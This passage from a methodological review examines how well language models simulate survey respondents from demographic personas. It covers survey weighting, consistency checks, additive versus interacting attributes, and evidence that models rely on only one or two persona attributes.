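where w is each person's weight. Suppose a group has 20 people, ten with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 3. Then n_eff is 40²/100 = 16, so the group is as informative as 16 people with equal weights. The ratio of the actual to the effective size, here 1.25, is the design effect.

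In the Pew data, the average design effect was between 1.8 and 2.0. With a design effect that large, a group of 20 has an effective size of only 10 or 11, and the floor for four equal options rises from 0.15 to about 0.21. Oversampling a minority does not necessarily reduce the effective size of that minority, because its members all receive lower weights and only differences between weights within the group reduce its effective size.

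A design effect of 1.8 should increase the noise by about a third, yet Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the distances between weighted halves were only 1 to 2% larger than their formula predicted. This is hard to explain unless the prediction already allowed for the weights. Until that is clear, it is safest to read the reported floors as minimums.

Weighting the survey responses also changes the target. For groups defined by two attributes, the weighted and unweighted distributions differed by an average TV of 0.053, nearly as large as the noise floor. This difference is far smaller than the models' errors, and the main results hardly changed when Rennard and Xypolopoulos dropped the weights. But it would be enough to reverse a close comparison between two good simulators.

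### Pooling several waves

Pooling 15 Pew waves with 30 Black Republicans each would not give a sample of 450. Each of these waves asked different questions, so pooling adds questions without adding answers to any one question. The waves also overlap because the American Trends Panel is a standing panel, and any two of them shared 60% of their respondents on average.

Pooling many questions still helps, because some chance errors cancel in the average and a result cannot depend on one odd topic. To check this, Rennard and Xypolopoulos recalculated their main results separately for odd and even waves, and the results held in both. However, 84% of the people in the smaller half were also in the other half. If the panel's Black Republicans happen to be unusually religious, they will be so in each wave, and asking them more questions would not show that they are unusual.

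The General Social Survey repeats many questions, so combining its waves enlarges the groups, but opinions change between waves. If 40% of a group agreed with a statement in 2016 and 60% did in 2022, a pooled figure of 50% may describe neither year. The increase in group size can also be modest. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* used the waves from 2016 to 2022, and the smallest of its 20 groups still had an effective size of only 268. Each group was defined by one attribute, and adding one or two more would reduce many of them to a few dozen people.

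Survey dates can distort the measured error even without pooling. The Pew surveys took place between 2017 and 2021, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave the models no date, so part of what they count as error may be real change in public opinion.

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to use every available human answer, even when the simulation is kept small to save money on model calls. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulated only about 100 respondents per question but compared them with distributions calculated from the full surveys.

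### Comparing a group with its parts

Researchers can also check a model's answers against each other, because a real group's distribution is always the weighted average of its subgroups' distributions:

P(answer | group) = Σ (subgroup's share of the group) × P(answer | subgroup).

We can check a model's estimates for consistency without interviewing anyone in the group. Suppose 40% of Black Republicans are women, and a model estimates that 30% of the women and 50% of the men worry a lot about paying their bills. Its estimate for all Black Republicans should then be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%. If it gives 55% when asked about the whole group directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

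We can rule out 55% without knowing the share of women, because no mixture of 30% and 50% can produce it. An answer of 45% would be possible only if women made up 25% of the group. If the answers to another question implied that women made up 70%, no single population could fit both answers.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, turned this logic into two tests. They asked models to answer as a man, as a woman and as an average person, rating on a six-point scale how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The weak test checks whether the average person's rating falls between the other two for a large enough proportion of claims. The strong test checks whether one fixed mixture of men and women can explain the average person's ratings for all the claims on a topic. The main results cover 96 cases, from six models, four divisive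 topics (abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ people) and four ways of asking for the average.

Only 12 of the 96 cases met the weak test when it required 80% of claims to pass, and only two did when it required 90%. Some fixed mixture was plausible in 19 cases.

A model can fail this test because of a small error. Llama 3's simulated men and women differed by an average of only 0.13 points on abortion claims, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.10. When two groups are that close, a slight change in wording can push the average outside the range between them. A pass can also be uninformative. Amazon's Titan model passed the strong test on LGBTQ claims with every possible mix of men and women, which suggests that its answers were too similar or too noisy to rule anything out. The word "average" is also ambiguous, since a typical person may not hold the mean opinion. Comparing Black Republicans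 with Black Republican men and women would avoid this ambiguity, but Neumann and colleagues tested only gender.

They also checked the models against common sense. Men and women should agree on how harmful it is to claim that a circle is round, but differ somewhat on how harmful claims about abortion are. Seven of nine models showed a significant gender gap on obvious claims like the one about the circle. The other two, GPT-4 and Mistral, showed no significant gap on abortion either.

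A researcher who cares about both accuracy and consistency has to measure both, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Neumann and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 further on people's ratings of 40 claims. Afterwards, its gender gaps were compatible with the human ones on every topic, up from 70% of topics, but its pass rate on the weak test, counted over several thresholds, fell from 44% to 19%.

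### Consistent answers that are still wrong

Passing the averaging check is necessary for a good simulation but not sufficient. *Population Fidelity* (2026) shows this with three equally large groups whose average opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 4, 5 and 6. One hypothetical model gives every group the distribution of the whole population. Another exaggerates the differences, with averages of 3.34, 5.00 and 6.66. A third has the right distributions but swaps those of two groups. Averaged over the groups, all three models reproduce the population exactly. A model that ignores the persona, like the first, will always pass.

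Li and colleagues found something close to this in real models when they tested what they call structural consistency, which means that a model stays equally accurate whether groups are defined broadly or narrowly. GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered two ANES questions, on abortion and on unauthorised immigrants. The researchers started with personas that had no attributes, then added sex, race, education and religion one at a time. They combined the narrower groups' answers using the survey's weights and checked whether the results matched the answers for the broader groups.

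On abortion, the more detailed personas gave a less accurate picture of national opinion. With up to three attributes, GPT-4's most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Once religion was added, the combined answers of the 395 personas favoured allowing it only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The largest Llama model made the same switch. Among the real respondents, about 50% chose the first position and 23% the second. This finding is firm because the national total is based on thousands of people, but the survey cannot show which of the 395 personas were inaccurate.

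Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4's accuracy for women fell from about 0.50 to 0.35 when they calculated it by aggregating four-attribute personas. This is weaker evidence, because their accuracy score is the chance that a simulated answer matches a randomly chosen real one, which rewards a model for always giving the most popular answer. On abortion, that strategy scores 0.56, GPT-4 scores 0.49, and a perfect copy of the real distributions scores only 0.44.

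The levels agreed much better on immigration, but this was because the answers barely varied. GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put more than 95% of the probability on a single option for nearly every persona, and answers that uniform will add up correctly however the population is divided.

### Matching national results without using the persona

Many researchers check a simulated panel by comparing its overall percentages with a published survey. Doudkin (2026) tested what a good match proves in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Each panel had up to 500 personas with four attributes, such as gender, age, region and education. The questions allowed several answers. The main comparison used three questions, which covered the media Americans use, recent events in their lives, and the issues Germans consider most important.

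As a control, Doudkin also asked the same models, with no persona, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The errors below are average differences from the real percentages, in points, over nine pairs of a model and a question:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Panel members select options | 12.39 |
| Model estimates the population directly, with no persona | 6.27 |
| Panel members give a probability for each option | 5.34 |

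The direct estimate beat the panel that selected options in all nine pairs, partly because the panel often left some options with no responses. In two of five models, for example, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22% of real Americans. Asking for probabilities solved this and gave the lowest average error, once Doudkin had scaled the answers to the German question's limit of two choices, but it beat the direct estimate in only four of the nine pairs. A model can evidently come close to national results without simulating anybody, so a close match is no evidence that it used the personas.

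Another control also suggests that the probabilities were not reliably matched to the right personas. Doudkin randomly shuffled the probabilities among the personas, which leaves every overall percentage unchanged, and then drew a set of choices for each persona. The spread in the number of options per person was almost as accurate as before. The pattern of which options people chose together became less accurate for some questions and more accurate for others. If the probabilities had been matched to the right personas, shuffling them should have consistently reduced accuracy.

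The most direct test used real groups defined by all four attributes. Doudkin chose three that each had more than 400 respondents in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study: Southern men aged 18 to 29 with no more than a high-school education, Southern men aged 30 to 44 with the same education, and Southern women over 65 with a four-year degree. For an option that 10% of a group choose, 400 respondents give an average sampling error of about 1.2 points before weighting, so noise is a minor problem. Nobody had published the results for these groups, so the models could not have memorised them.

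On the life-events question, repeating the national percentages for every group gave an average error of 7.00 points. Two models answering with the personas averaged 7.65, even when Doudkin took the better of the two panel methods in each case. The panel and the national percentages each had the lower error in three of the six comparisons. The groups were chosen because they differed most from the country, which should have favoured a method that uses the persona. Some might have looked unusual only by chance, but recalculating the results from a random half of each group's respondents changed the error of the national percentages only from 7.00 to 6.97.

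Doudkin, whose company has a commercial interest in simulated panels, then tried 30 groups with at least 300 respondents each, chosen to range from typical to unusual. The national percentages were again more accurate on life events, with an error of 4.85 points, compared with 6.08 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.09 for Gemini 3.7 Flash when the models gave probabilities. But the models were fairly good at ranking the groups. For the typical option, the simulated and real differences between groups correlated at 0.79 for Claude and 0.86 for Gemini. The wide range of groups probably raised these correlations, which Doudkin treats as exploratory. On media use, two of four models were more accurate than the national percentages, with errors of 6.67 and 6.33 points compared with 7.57. The personas therefore had some effect, largely in the right direction, but the models often started from the wrong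 overall level.

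## How real opinions combine across attributes

Ignoring one of two attributes matters only if both affect what real people think. A test of simulated Black Republicans therefore needs an assumption about how the two attributes combine to shape real opinions. The simplest is that the shift for Black people and the shift for Republicans add up. Pew's data suggest that this is roughly right on average for groups large enough to measure, but it can be badly wrong for a particular group, and not always because the attributes interact.

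### Adding two shifts

The additive prediction for people with attributes A and B is

p(A and B) ≈ p(A) + p(B) − p(population),

where each p is a distribution of answers. Subtracting the population's distribution is necessary because it is the starting point for both groups and would otherwise count twice. In terms of shifts, the rule is that the shift for the pair equals the shift for A plus the shift for B. For three attributes, we add three distributions and subtract the population's twice.

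On Pew's question about paying bills, the shares of people who worried a lot, a little and not at all were (0.34, 0.40, 0.26) in the population and (0.12, 0.43, 0.45) among those earning $100,000 or more. If the shares among people over 65 were (0.26, 0.41, 0.33), which are invented figures, the prediction for high earners over 65 would be (0.04, 0.44, 0.52).

If only 19% of the older group worried a lot, the prediction for that answer would be −3%, which is impossible. In such cases, Rennard and Xypolopoulos set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. They had to do this for 15% of the attribute pairs in their main test of the rule.

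Statisticians more often avoid impossible values by adding log-odds. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A typical example is the baseline regression in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019). In that regression, a person's log-odds of saying yes are the sum of separate terms for state, age and income, with no interactions.

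The two kinds of addition agree closely when shifts are small and the population is not near 0% or 100%. In these examples, both attributes have the same effect:

| Population | Group with either attribute | Both, adding probabilities | Both, adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 90% | 130% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 22% |

Whether there is an interaction can therefore depend on the scale. If 84% of the pair in the second row say yes, there is no interaction in log-odds but a six-point interaction in probabilities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos add probabilities, arguing that the average shifts in the Pew data are small. That is reasonable for a typical question, but less so for questions such as vote choice, on which some groups are nearly unanimous.

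### When attributes overlap

The additive prediction can also fail when the attributes' effects do add up exactly. Let the probability of supporting a policy be

0.3 + 0.2A + 0.3B,

where A and B are 1 for people who have the attribute and 0 for everyone else. There is no interaction, and people with both attributes support the policy with a probability of 0.80. Half the population has each attribute, so overall support is 0.55.

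If the attributes are unrelated, a quarter of the population has both. Support is 0.65 among people with A and 0.70 among people with B, so the prediction is 0.65 + 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.80, which is correct. If 40% of the population has both, most people with A also have B and vice versa, which raises support to 0.74 among people with A and 0.76 among people with B. The prediction becomes 0.95, although the true figure is still 0.80. Adding log-odds instead gives 0.88, which is closer but still too high.

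The prediction is too high because each group's average already includes part of the other attribute's effect. If b and c are the effects of A and B, the error is

b × [P(A | B) − P(A)] + c × [P(B | A) − P(B)].

Both brackets are zero when the attributes are unrelated, positive when they tend to occur together and negative when they rarely do.

Few Black Americans are Republicans. Suppose that 40% of people who are neither Black nor Republican support some policy, that being Republican adds 40 points and that being Black subtracts 20, so 60% of Black Republicans support it. If 12% of the population is Black, 40% is Republican and 10% of Black people are Republicans, support is 24% among Black people, 79% among Republicans and 54% overall. The additive prediction for Black Republicans is 50%, ten points too low. Support among Black people is low partly because few of them are Republicans,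 and the additive rule wrongly applies that part of the gap to Black Republicans too.

These figures are invented, but they show that a gap between the additive prediction and a real group's answers does not by itself establish an interaction. A regression that includes both attributes avoids this problem because it estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant.

### The rule in Pew's data

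Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the rule on every pair of attributes with at least 100 respondents to a question. They compared each pair's real shift with the sum of the two single shifts, and with whichever single shift fitted better. They measured fit by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two shifts and ignores their size. It is 1 if the shifts move answers in the same proportions and −1 if they move answers in exactly opposite directions.

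The sum of the two single-attribute shifts fit the pair's real shift better than the better single shift did in 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons. This test favours the single shifts, because the researchers pick the better of the two after seeing the pair's real shift. If both attributes shift opinion in similar directions, the sum and the better single shift fit about equally well, and sampling noise often decides which fits better. To find out how the sum would score if the additive rule held exactly, Rennard and Xypolopoulos constructed artificial groups that followed the rule and drew samples of the same size as the real ones. The sum fit better in 49.3% of those comparisons. With at least 200 respondents per group, the figures were 47.8% for real people and 52.5% for the artificial groups.

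They attribute the remaining gap of about five points to noise, because both rates rise as the groups get larger. This is not very convincing, since the artificial samples already contained sampling noise and the gap barely narrowed (from 4.9 points to 4.7) when the minimum group size doubled. Survey weights might explain some of the gap, since the artificial samples had none. The rest probably reflects real departures from the rule, from either overlap or interaction.

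Members of a pair also belong to both of its single-attribute groups, so the prediction shares some chance errors with the answers it is tested against. Among pairs with 100 to 199 respondents, however, the sum's win rate was 38% to 41% whether the pair made up a small or a large part of those groups. Shared respondents therefore don't seem to affect the result much.

A second test doesn't depend on picking a winner. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the weights α and β that best reproduce each pair's shift as

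α × (shift for A) + β × (shift for B).

Both weights would be 1 if real opinions followed the rule perfectly, and one would be 1 and the other 0 if only one attribute mattered. The median weight was 0.95 for each attribute, and the median sum of the two weights was 1.83 (the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians). This is good evidence that both attributes normally matter and that neither replaces the other. But the weights varied widely across individual pairs and questions. Sampling noise would cause much of that variation, and the variation could hide real interactions in both directions.

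The size of the shifts is also close to additive. After a correction for noise, the squared distance of real pairs from the population was 0.0008 lower than the rule predicted, compared with an average of 0.0147 for all pairs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call this essentially zero, although the confidence interval excludes zero. A small shortfall could arise in at least two ways even if people with both attributes aren't unusual. Attributes that tend to occur together make the prediction too large, as above, and effects that add in log-odds often add up to less in probabilities.

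### Why groups still become more distinctive

The same data show combination groups moving further from the population with each attribute. The measure is squared distance, the sum of the squared entries of a group's shift, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos again corrected for noise:

| Attributes | Average squared distance | Relative to one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0082 | 1.0 |
| Two | 0.0147 | 1.8 |
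| Three | 0.0204 | 2.5 |

Groups can become more distinctive in this way even if the effects of their attributes simply add up and no new opinions emerge where attributes meet. Suppose two attributes each shift agreement with a statement by 10 points. A group with both attributes differs from the population by 20 points if the shifts are in the same direction, and matches it if they are in opposite directions. Averaged over equal numbers of both cases, the squared distance is (20² + 0²)/2 = 200, twice the 100 for a single attribute.

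In general,

|shift A + shift B|² = |shift A|² + |shift B|² + 2 × (shift A · shift B),

where the last term is the sum of the products of matching entries. If shifts agree as often as they conflict, this term averages out to zero. Two attributes of equal strength then double the squared distance and three triple it. The real increase is 2.5 times, somewhat less than simple addition would produce, so it is not a sign of interactions.

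The increase may fall short of three times partly because the rarest combinations drop out for lack of respondents, leaving larger groups that are closer to the population. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the calculation separately for each set of three kinds of attribute, such as race, gender and income, the median increase was 2.9 times, with a range of 2.1 to 4.6.

The figure of 2.5 also sounds larger than it is because it compares squared distances. Ordinary distance increases by a factor of about 1.6, which is still large enough that a simulator misses a real difference if it leaves groups with three attributes as close to the population as groups with one.

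How much another attribute adds depends on the subject. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, used a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations. Dividing respondents into more groups by combinations of attributes did not significantly raise the share of variation between groups. This suggests that not every extra attribute makes groups more distinctive, but it doesn't contradict the Pew result, because the study measured people's experience of violence rather than their opinions.

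### Measuring interactions directly

Health researchers use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) to separate additive effects from interactions across many groups at once. According to *The statistical advantages of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Leckie, 2025), researchers developed it because conventional studies either assumed additivity or often tested just one interaction between two attributes.

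*A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method with a two-step analysis of simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people. Sex, race, education, income and age divide these people into 384 groups.

1. The first model treats each person's reading as the overall average, plus a deviation for their group, plus a deviation for the individual. The variance of the group deviations measures how much the groups differ.
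2. The second model adds a separate effect for each attribute, such as being female or over 60. The group deviation is now whatever these effects leave unexplained, which is the interaction.

In the example, additive effects accounted for 91% of the variance between groups, which fell from 9.33 in the first model to 0.80 in the second. The second model needs 13 coefficients plus the variance of the interactions, while an ordinary regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients. The second model also estimates each attribute's effect with the others held constant, so it doesn't count overlapping attributes twice.

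The 91% comes from invented data, so it isn't evidence about real people. Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach*, a reply to critics, that the additive share also tends to be large in real studies, but it need not be as large as 91%. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, age alone accounted for 48% of the variance between groups, immigration status for 18%, income for 6%, and race and gender for 5% each. If these shares can fairly be added, they total 82%, and interactions could account for most of the remainder.

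Interactions can be substantial even when additive effects account for most of the variance, because variance is a squared quantity. In the tutorial's data, the interactions have a standard deviation of √0.80 = 0.9 units, compared with √9.33 = 3.1 for the overall differences between groups. The typical interaction is therefore almost 30% as large as the typical group difference, even though interactions account for only 9% of the variance.

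Evans and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. The share is a summary of all the groups, so 383 of them could be additive while the last has a strong interaction. The method also pulls the estimates for small groups towards the additive prediction. This is usually sensible, since an extreme average based on ten people is probably a fluke, but it can also hide real interactions. The fraction of an apparent interaction that survives is roughly

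variance of interactions / (variance of interactions + individual variance / n),

where n is the number of respondents in the group. With the tutorial's variances of 0.80 and 90.27, that is 47% for a group of 100 people, 21% for a group of 30 and 8% for a group of ten. For a group as small as the Black Republicans in a Pew survey, finding little interaction would mean very little.

### Interactions in US voting

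Political scientists have found clear interactions in how Americans vote. *Deep Interactions with MRP* (Ghitza and Gelman, 2013) estimated turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections for small groups that combine several demographic and geographic attributes. MRP, or multilevel regression and poststratification, fits a regression to survey answers and then weights each group's estimate by the group's size in the population. Ghitza and Gelman extended it so that the effect of one attribute could vary with another.

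Goplerud (2024) reports in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP* that adding interactions revealed considerably subtler patterns than traditional methods could. Goplerud also warns that leaving out important interactions can make the estimates worse.

The details of such patterns can be less reliable than their general shape. In a preregistered analysis of the 2008 election, Lei and colleagues (2017) found the same general relationship between income and voting as in the earlier work, but some states looked different, according to *Deep Interactions with MRP*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The entry records the outcome as mixed.

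If gender had a purely additive effect on voting, the gap between men's and women's votes would be the same at every age and level of education. *Wanna know what happened in 2016* (Gelman, 2018) reports that in polls before the 2016 election, the gap grew with age, and that in most states it was larger among the least and most educated than among people in between. The choice of scale might explain part of the increase with age, because a constant gap in log-odds is wider in percentage points where the vote is more evenly split. The education pattern is harder to explain that way, since the least and most educated would both have to be more evenly split than people in between.

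### Where addition is a safe assumption

These voting patterns are compatible with the Pew result. The two may differ because the Pew result summarizes pairs of attributes over more than a thousand questions, while the voting studies cover a single choice in finer groups. A median weight of 0.95 would hardly change if a few dozen questions had strong interactions. This explanation seems likelier than the one Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest, which is that groups' opinions can be close to additive while interactions matter for predicting individuals. They cite Ghitza and Gelman for the second point, but Ghitza and Gelman made estimates for small groups, not individuals.

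Interactions may matter less for individuals than for groups. In the tutorial's simulated data, they make up only 0.9% of the variance left after accounting for additive effects, because people within a group differ so much. Adding them would barely improve a guess about one person, but it could noticeably change the estimate of a group's average. A post in the blog series *Survey Statistics*, citing Kuh and colleagues (2023), makes the related point that the model with the lowest error for individuals is not always the best one for estimating a population average. Silicon sampling is usually meant to estimate the opinions of groups, so interactions shouldn't be ignored just because they barely improve predictions for individuals.

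Adding the effects of two attributes describes their combination well when averaged over many questions. For one question about one group, the sum is a sensible first guess but could be off by several points. An error that large is most likely when the attributes rarely occur together, when opinion is close to unanimous, or when earlier research has found an interaction between the attributes on that subject.

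The direct evidence also leaves out many of the groups for which simulation is most attractive. The Pew test's minimum of 100 respondents excluded pairs as rare as Black Republicans, and the test did not cover triples, such as Black Republican women. All of the data come from closed questions that one panel of Americans answered in English between 2017 and 2021. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say they have not tested whether the result holds elsewhere. The overlaps and interactions could be quite different, for example, in a country where religion and region divide people more sharply than party.

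## Whether models combine the attributes they are given

Averaged over many questions, the shift in opinion among real people with two attributes is close to the sum of the shifts associated with each attribute. A model that simulates Black Republicans should therefore use both race and party. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models do this and concluded that they use little more than one of the two attributes. However, some of their main figures would be much the same even if the models combined attributes perfectly, because the models make a large error that is common to all personas. Versions of the test that remove this error still suggest that models use little more than one attribute, but the evidence is weaker.

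### A contest between two explanations

Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave personas with one, two or three attributes to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. They collected 21.1 million simulated answer distributions, including those from follow-up checks, on questions from the Pew surveys.

A simulated distribution doesn't show which attributes the model used, so the researchers looked at its errors. Suppose a model overestimates how many Black people worry a lot about paying their bills and how many Republicans don't worry at all. Its answers for Black Republicans should contain both errors if it uses both race and party, but only the first if it ignores party.

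For each pair of attributes and each question, the test has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's error for each single-attribute group and for the pair.
2. Measure how closely the pair's error points in the same direction as the sum of the two single errors, and as each single error alone. The measure is again cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions.
3. Award the contest to the sum or to the better of the two single errors, whichever has the higher similarity.

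Here is an example with invented errors for the three answers "a lot", "a little" and "not at all". The error for Black people is (+0.10, −0.10, 0.00) and the error for Republicans is (0.00, −0.10, +0.10), so their sum is (+0.10, −0.20, +0.10). The table shows the contest for two possible errors in the model's answers for Black Republicans:

| Error for Black Republicans | Similarity to the sum | To the error for Black people | To the error for Republicans |
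|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.08, −0.18, +0.10) | **1.00** | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| (+0.09, −0.10, +0.01) | 0.91 | **1.00** | 0.58 |

The sum does better than the alternatives in the top row, as expected if the model used both attributes. In the bottom row, the model seems to have ignored party.

With GPT-4o-mini, the better single error won 78.4% of about 336,000 contests.

### Why the win rate needs calibration

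50% is not the right baseline for the win rate of 78.4%, because picking the better of two single candidates gives them an advantage over the sum, as in the contest on real opinions. Random variation can also decide close contests, and many were very close. The median difference in similarity was 0.023, and the difference was below 0.01 in 35% of contests.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same comparison on artificial pairs for which they knew the right answer. In one set, the pair's error was the sum of GPT-4o-mini's two single errors, and in the other it was the larger of the two. They added random variation to both sets, taken from the differences between four repeated runs of the same survey wave and divided by √2 because a difference between two runs contains the noise of both.

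The better single error won 40.3% of contests when the errors truly added up, and 84.3% when the model truly kept one attribute. The collapse index places the observed rate between these two endpoints:

(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87.

An index of 0 means that the errors add up, and 1 means that one attribute has replaced both. GPT-4o-mini's 0.87 could mean that it ignores one attribute in 87% of pairs, or that it uses both in most pairs but gives one far more weight. The contest cannot distinguish between these cases.

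Small survey samples do not explain the result. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos kept only pairs with at least 200 real respondents, GPT-4o-mini's win rate fell by about one percentage point, to 77.3%. The number of answer options affects the raw rate, which was 84% with two options and 52% with twelve, but after calibration the index was almost the same for questions with three to five options (0.84) and six to eight (0.82).

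### Results for two and three attributes

The results were similar for all eight models. The indices below use each model's own run-to-run variation, which changes the figure for GPT-4o-mini slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86:

| Model | Better single error wins (pairs) | Index (pairs) | Sum wins (triples) | Index (triples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
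| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

For personas with three attributes, such as Black Republican women, the sum of the three single-attribute errors is compared with six alternatives, which are the three single errors and the model's errors for the three pairs within the triple. The sum would win 67.2% of contests if the errors added up and 6.6% if one attribute replaced all three. For GPT-4o-mini, it won 7.8%, so the index is (67.2 − 7.8)/(67.2 − 6.6) = 0.98. Across the seven models tested on triples, a pair won 52% to 66% of contests, and a single attribute won about a third. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models have an "identity budget" of one to two attributes.

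GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the test, answered questions from only two of the 15 waves, one on crime, safety and personal worries and the other on science. The triples for these models used only age, gender, race and income. On those two waves, GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, but its win rate for single errors was about the same. GPT-5.5 described each group more accurately but did not appear to combine attributes any better.

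### Other readouts, instructions and reasoning

The readout might explain this result. In the main test, the model divided 1,000 imagined respondents among the answers, which could discourage it from using every attribute. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the contest for pairs with two other readouts, asking for one simulated person's answers at a time and reading the probabilities of the answer letters. Across five models, the better single error won between 75.3% and 83.4% of contests, whichever readout they used.

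They also changed the prompt, although only for one survey wave and one or two models at a time. Replacing the "expert demographic researcher" in the instructions with a neutral survey simulator, or asking the model to simulate individual people, changed the rates for Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about two points at most. More direct requests did not help either:

| | Usual prompt | Told to use both attributes | Told to reason step by step |
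|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 83.1% | 85.5% |

If step-by-step reasoning helped a model to combine attributes, these rates should have fallen. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they rose.

Models might also appear to collapse because they have memorised published poll results. Tables for single-attribute groups, such as all Republicans, are easy to find online, while tables for combinations are rare, so a model might recall the table for Republicans and use it for Black Republicans. If so, collapse should be most common where the model's single-attribute answers are most accurate, since those answers are the most likely to come from memory. Rennard and Xypolopoulos split GPT-4o-mini's contests into three equal groups by this accuracy and found almost identical collapse rates of 78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%. Memory therefore seems unlikely to be the main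 cause.

### An error shared by every persona

Much of the error is the same across personas. For example, GPT-4o-mini gives too many refusals whether the persona is a Republican, a Catholic or an average American. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the error for the average American was 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as the error for a typical pair of attributes. The error for a randomly chosen, unrelated attribute had a median similarity of 0.84 to the pair's error, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single error, so most of the similarity had little to do with the persona's attributes.

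Call the shared error P, and let a and b be the extra errors that attributes A and B add. If a model combines attributes perfectly, its errors are:

- P + a for people with A
- P + b for people with B
- P + a + b for people with both

The sum of the single errors is 2P + a + b, which counts the shared error P twice. The sum therefore matches the pair's error poorly, even though the model combines the attributes correctly.

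This reference's own calculation, with invented lengths, illustrates the size of this problem. Suppose P has length 1, a and b each have length 0.3, and all three are at right angles to each other. In coordinates, the errors are then (1, 0.3, 0) for A, (1, 0, 0.3) for B and (1, 0.3, 0.3) for the pair, while the errors for A and B sum to (2, 0.3, 0.3).

Rennard and Xypolopoulos divide the length of the pair's error by the length of the sum and report a median ratio of 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini. In this example, the ratio is √1.18/√4.18 ≈ 0.53.

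The other measure is the sum α + β, where α and β are the weights for which α times A's error plus β times B's error best fits the pair's error. Its median across seven models is 0.98, which they interpret as one attribute's worth of weight. In the example, each weight is 2.18/4.18 = 0.52, so the sum is 1.04.

The table adds a model that combines attributes perfectly but has unequal extra errors (0.40 for A and 0.15 for B), and a model that ignores B completely:

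| | Total weight | Larger weight as a share of the total | Pair's error relative to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines both, equal extra errors | 1.04 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Combines both, unequal extra errors | 1.02 | 86% | 0.53 |
| Ignores B | 1.00 | 100% | 0.51 |
| **Reported medians** | **0.98** | **88%** | **0.59** |

We should expect a total near 1 and a ratio near 0.5 whether or not a model combines its attributes, so these two figures do not show collapse. The lopsided weights are not good evidence for it either, since a model that combines attributes perfectly can produce them when one attribute adds a larger error than the other. Rennard and Xypolopoulos contrast the models' total with 1.83 for real people, but the human figure comes from shifts, which contain no shared error.

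The shared error can also change whether the sum or the better single error scores higher. With equal extra errors, the sum still scores higher, at 0.98 against 0.96. With the unequal ones it scores lower, at 0.981 against 0.990, even though the model has combined the attributes perfectly.

Triples are affected more, because the sum counts the shared error three times. If three attributes each add an error of 0.3, the sum has a similarity of 0.953 to the triple's error, while the error for any pair within the triple has a similarity of 0.964. The sum would therefore lose to a pair even if the model combined attributes perfectly, and pairs did win most often in the real contests. The calibration does not correct for this, because the artificial additive errors also count the shared error several times.

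### Removing the shared error

Rennard and Xypolopoulos recognised the double counting and ran a corrected version of the contest. They subtracted the error for the average American once from the sum, which leaves P + a + b, exactly what a perfect combiner would produce. GPT-4o-mini's win rate for single errors fell from 78.4% to 73.6%, and the calibration endpoints moved to 35.5% and 83.1%. Its corrected index is therefore

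(73.6 − 35.5) / (83.1 − 35.5) = 0.80.

The corrected index ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across models. This is much better evidence of collapse than the fitted weights, because a shared error can no longer produce the result. The paper also corrects the comparison for triples and reports that its conclusions did not change, but it gives no corrected index for triples, so the claim about three attributes is less secure than the claim about two.

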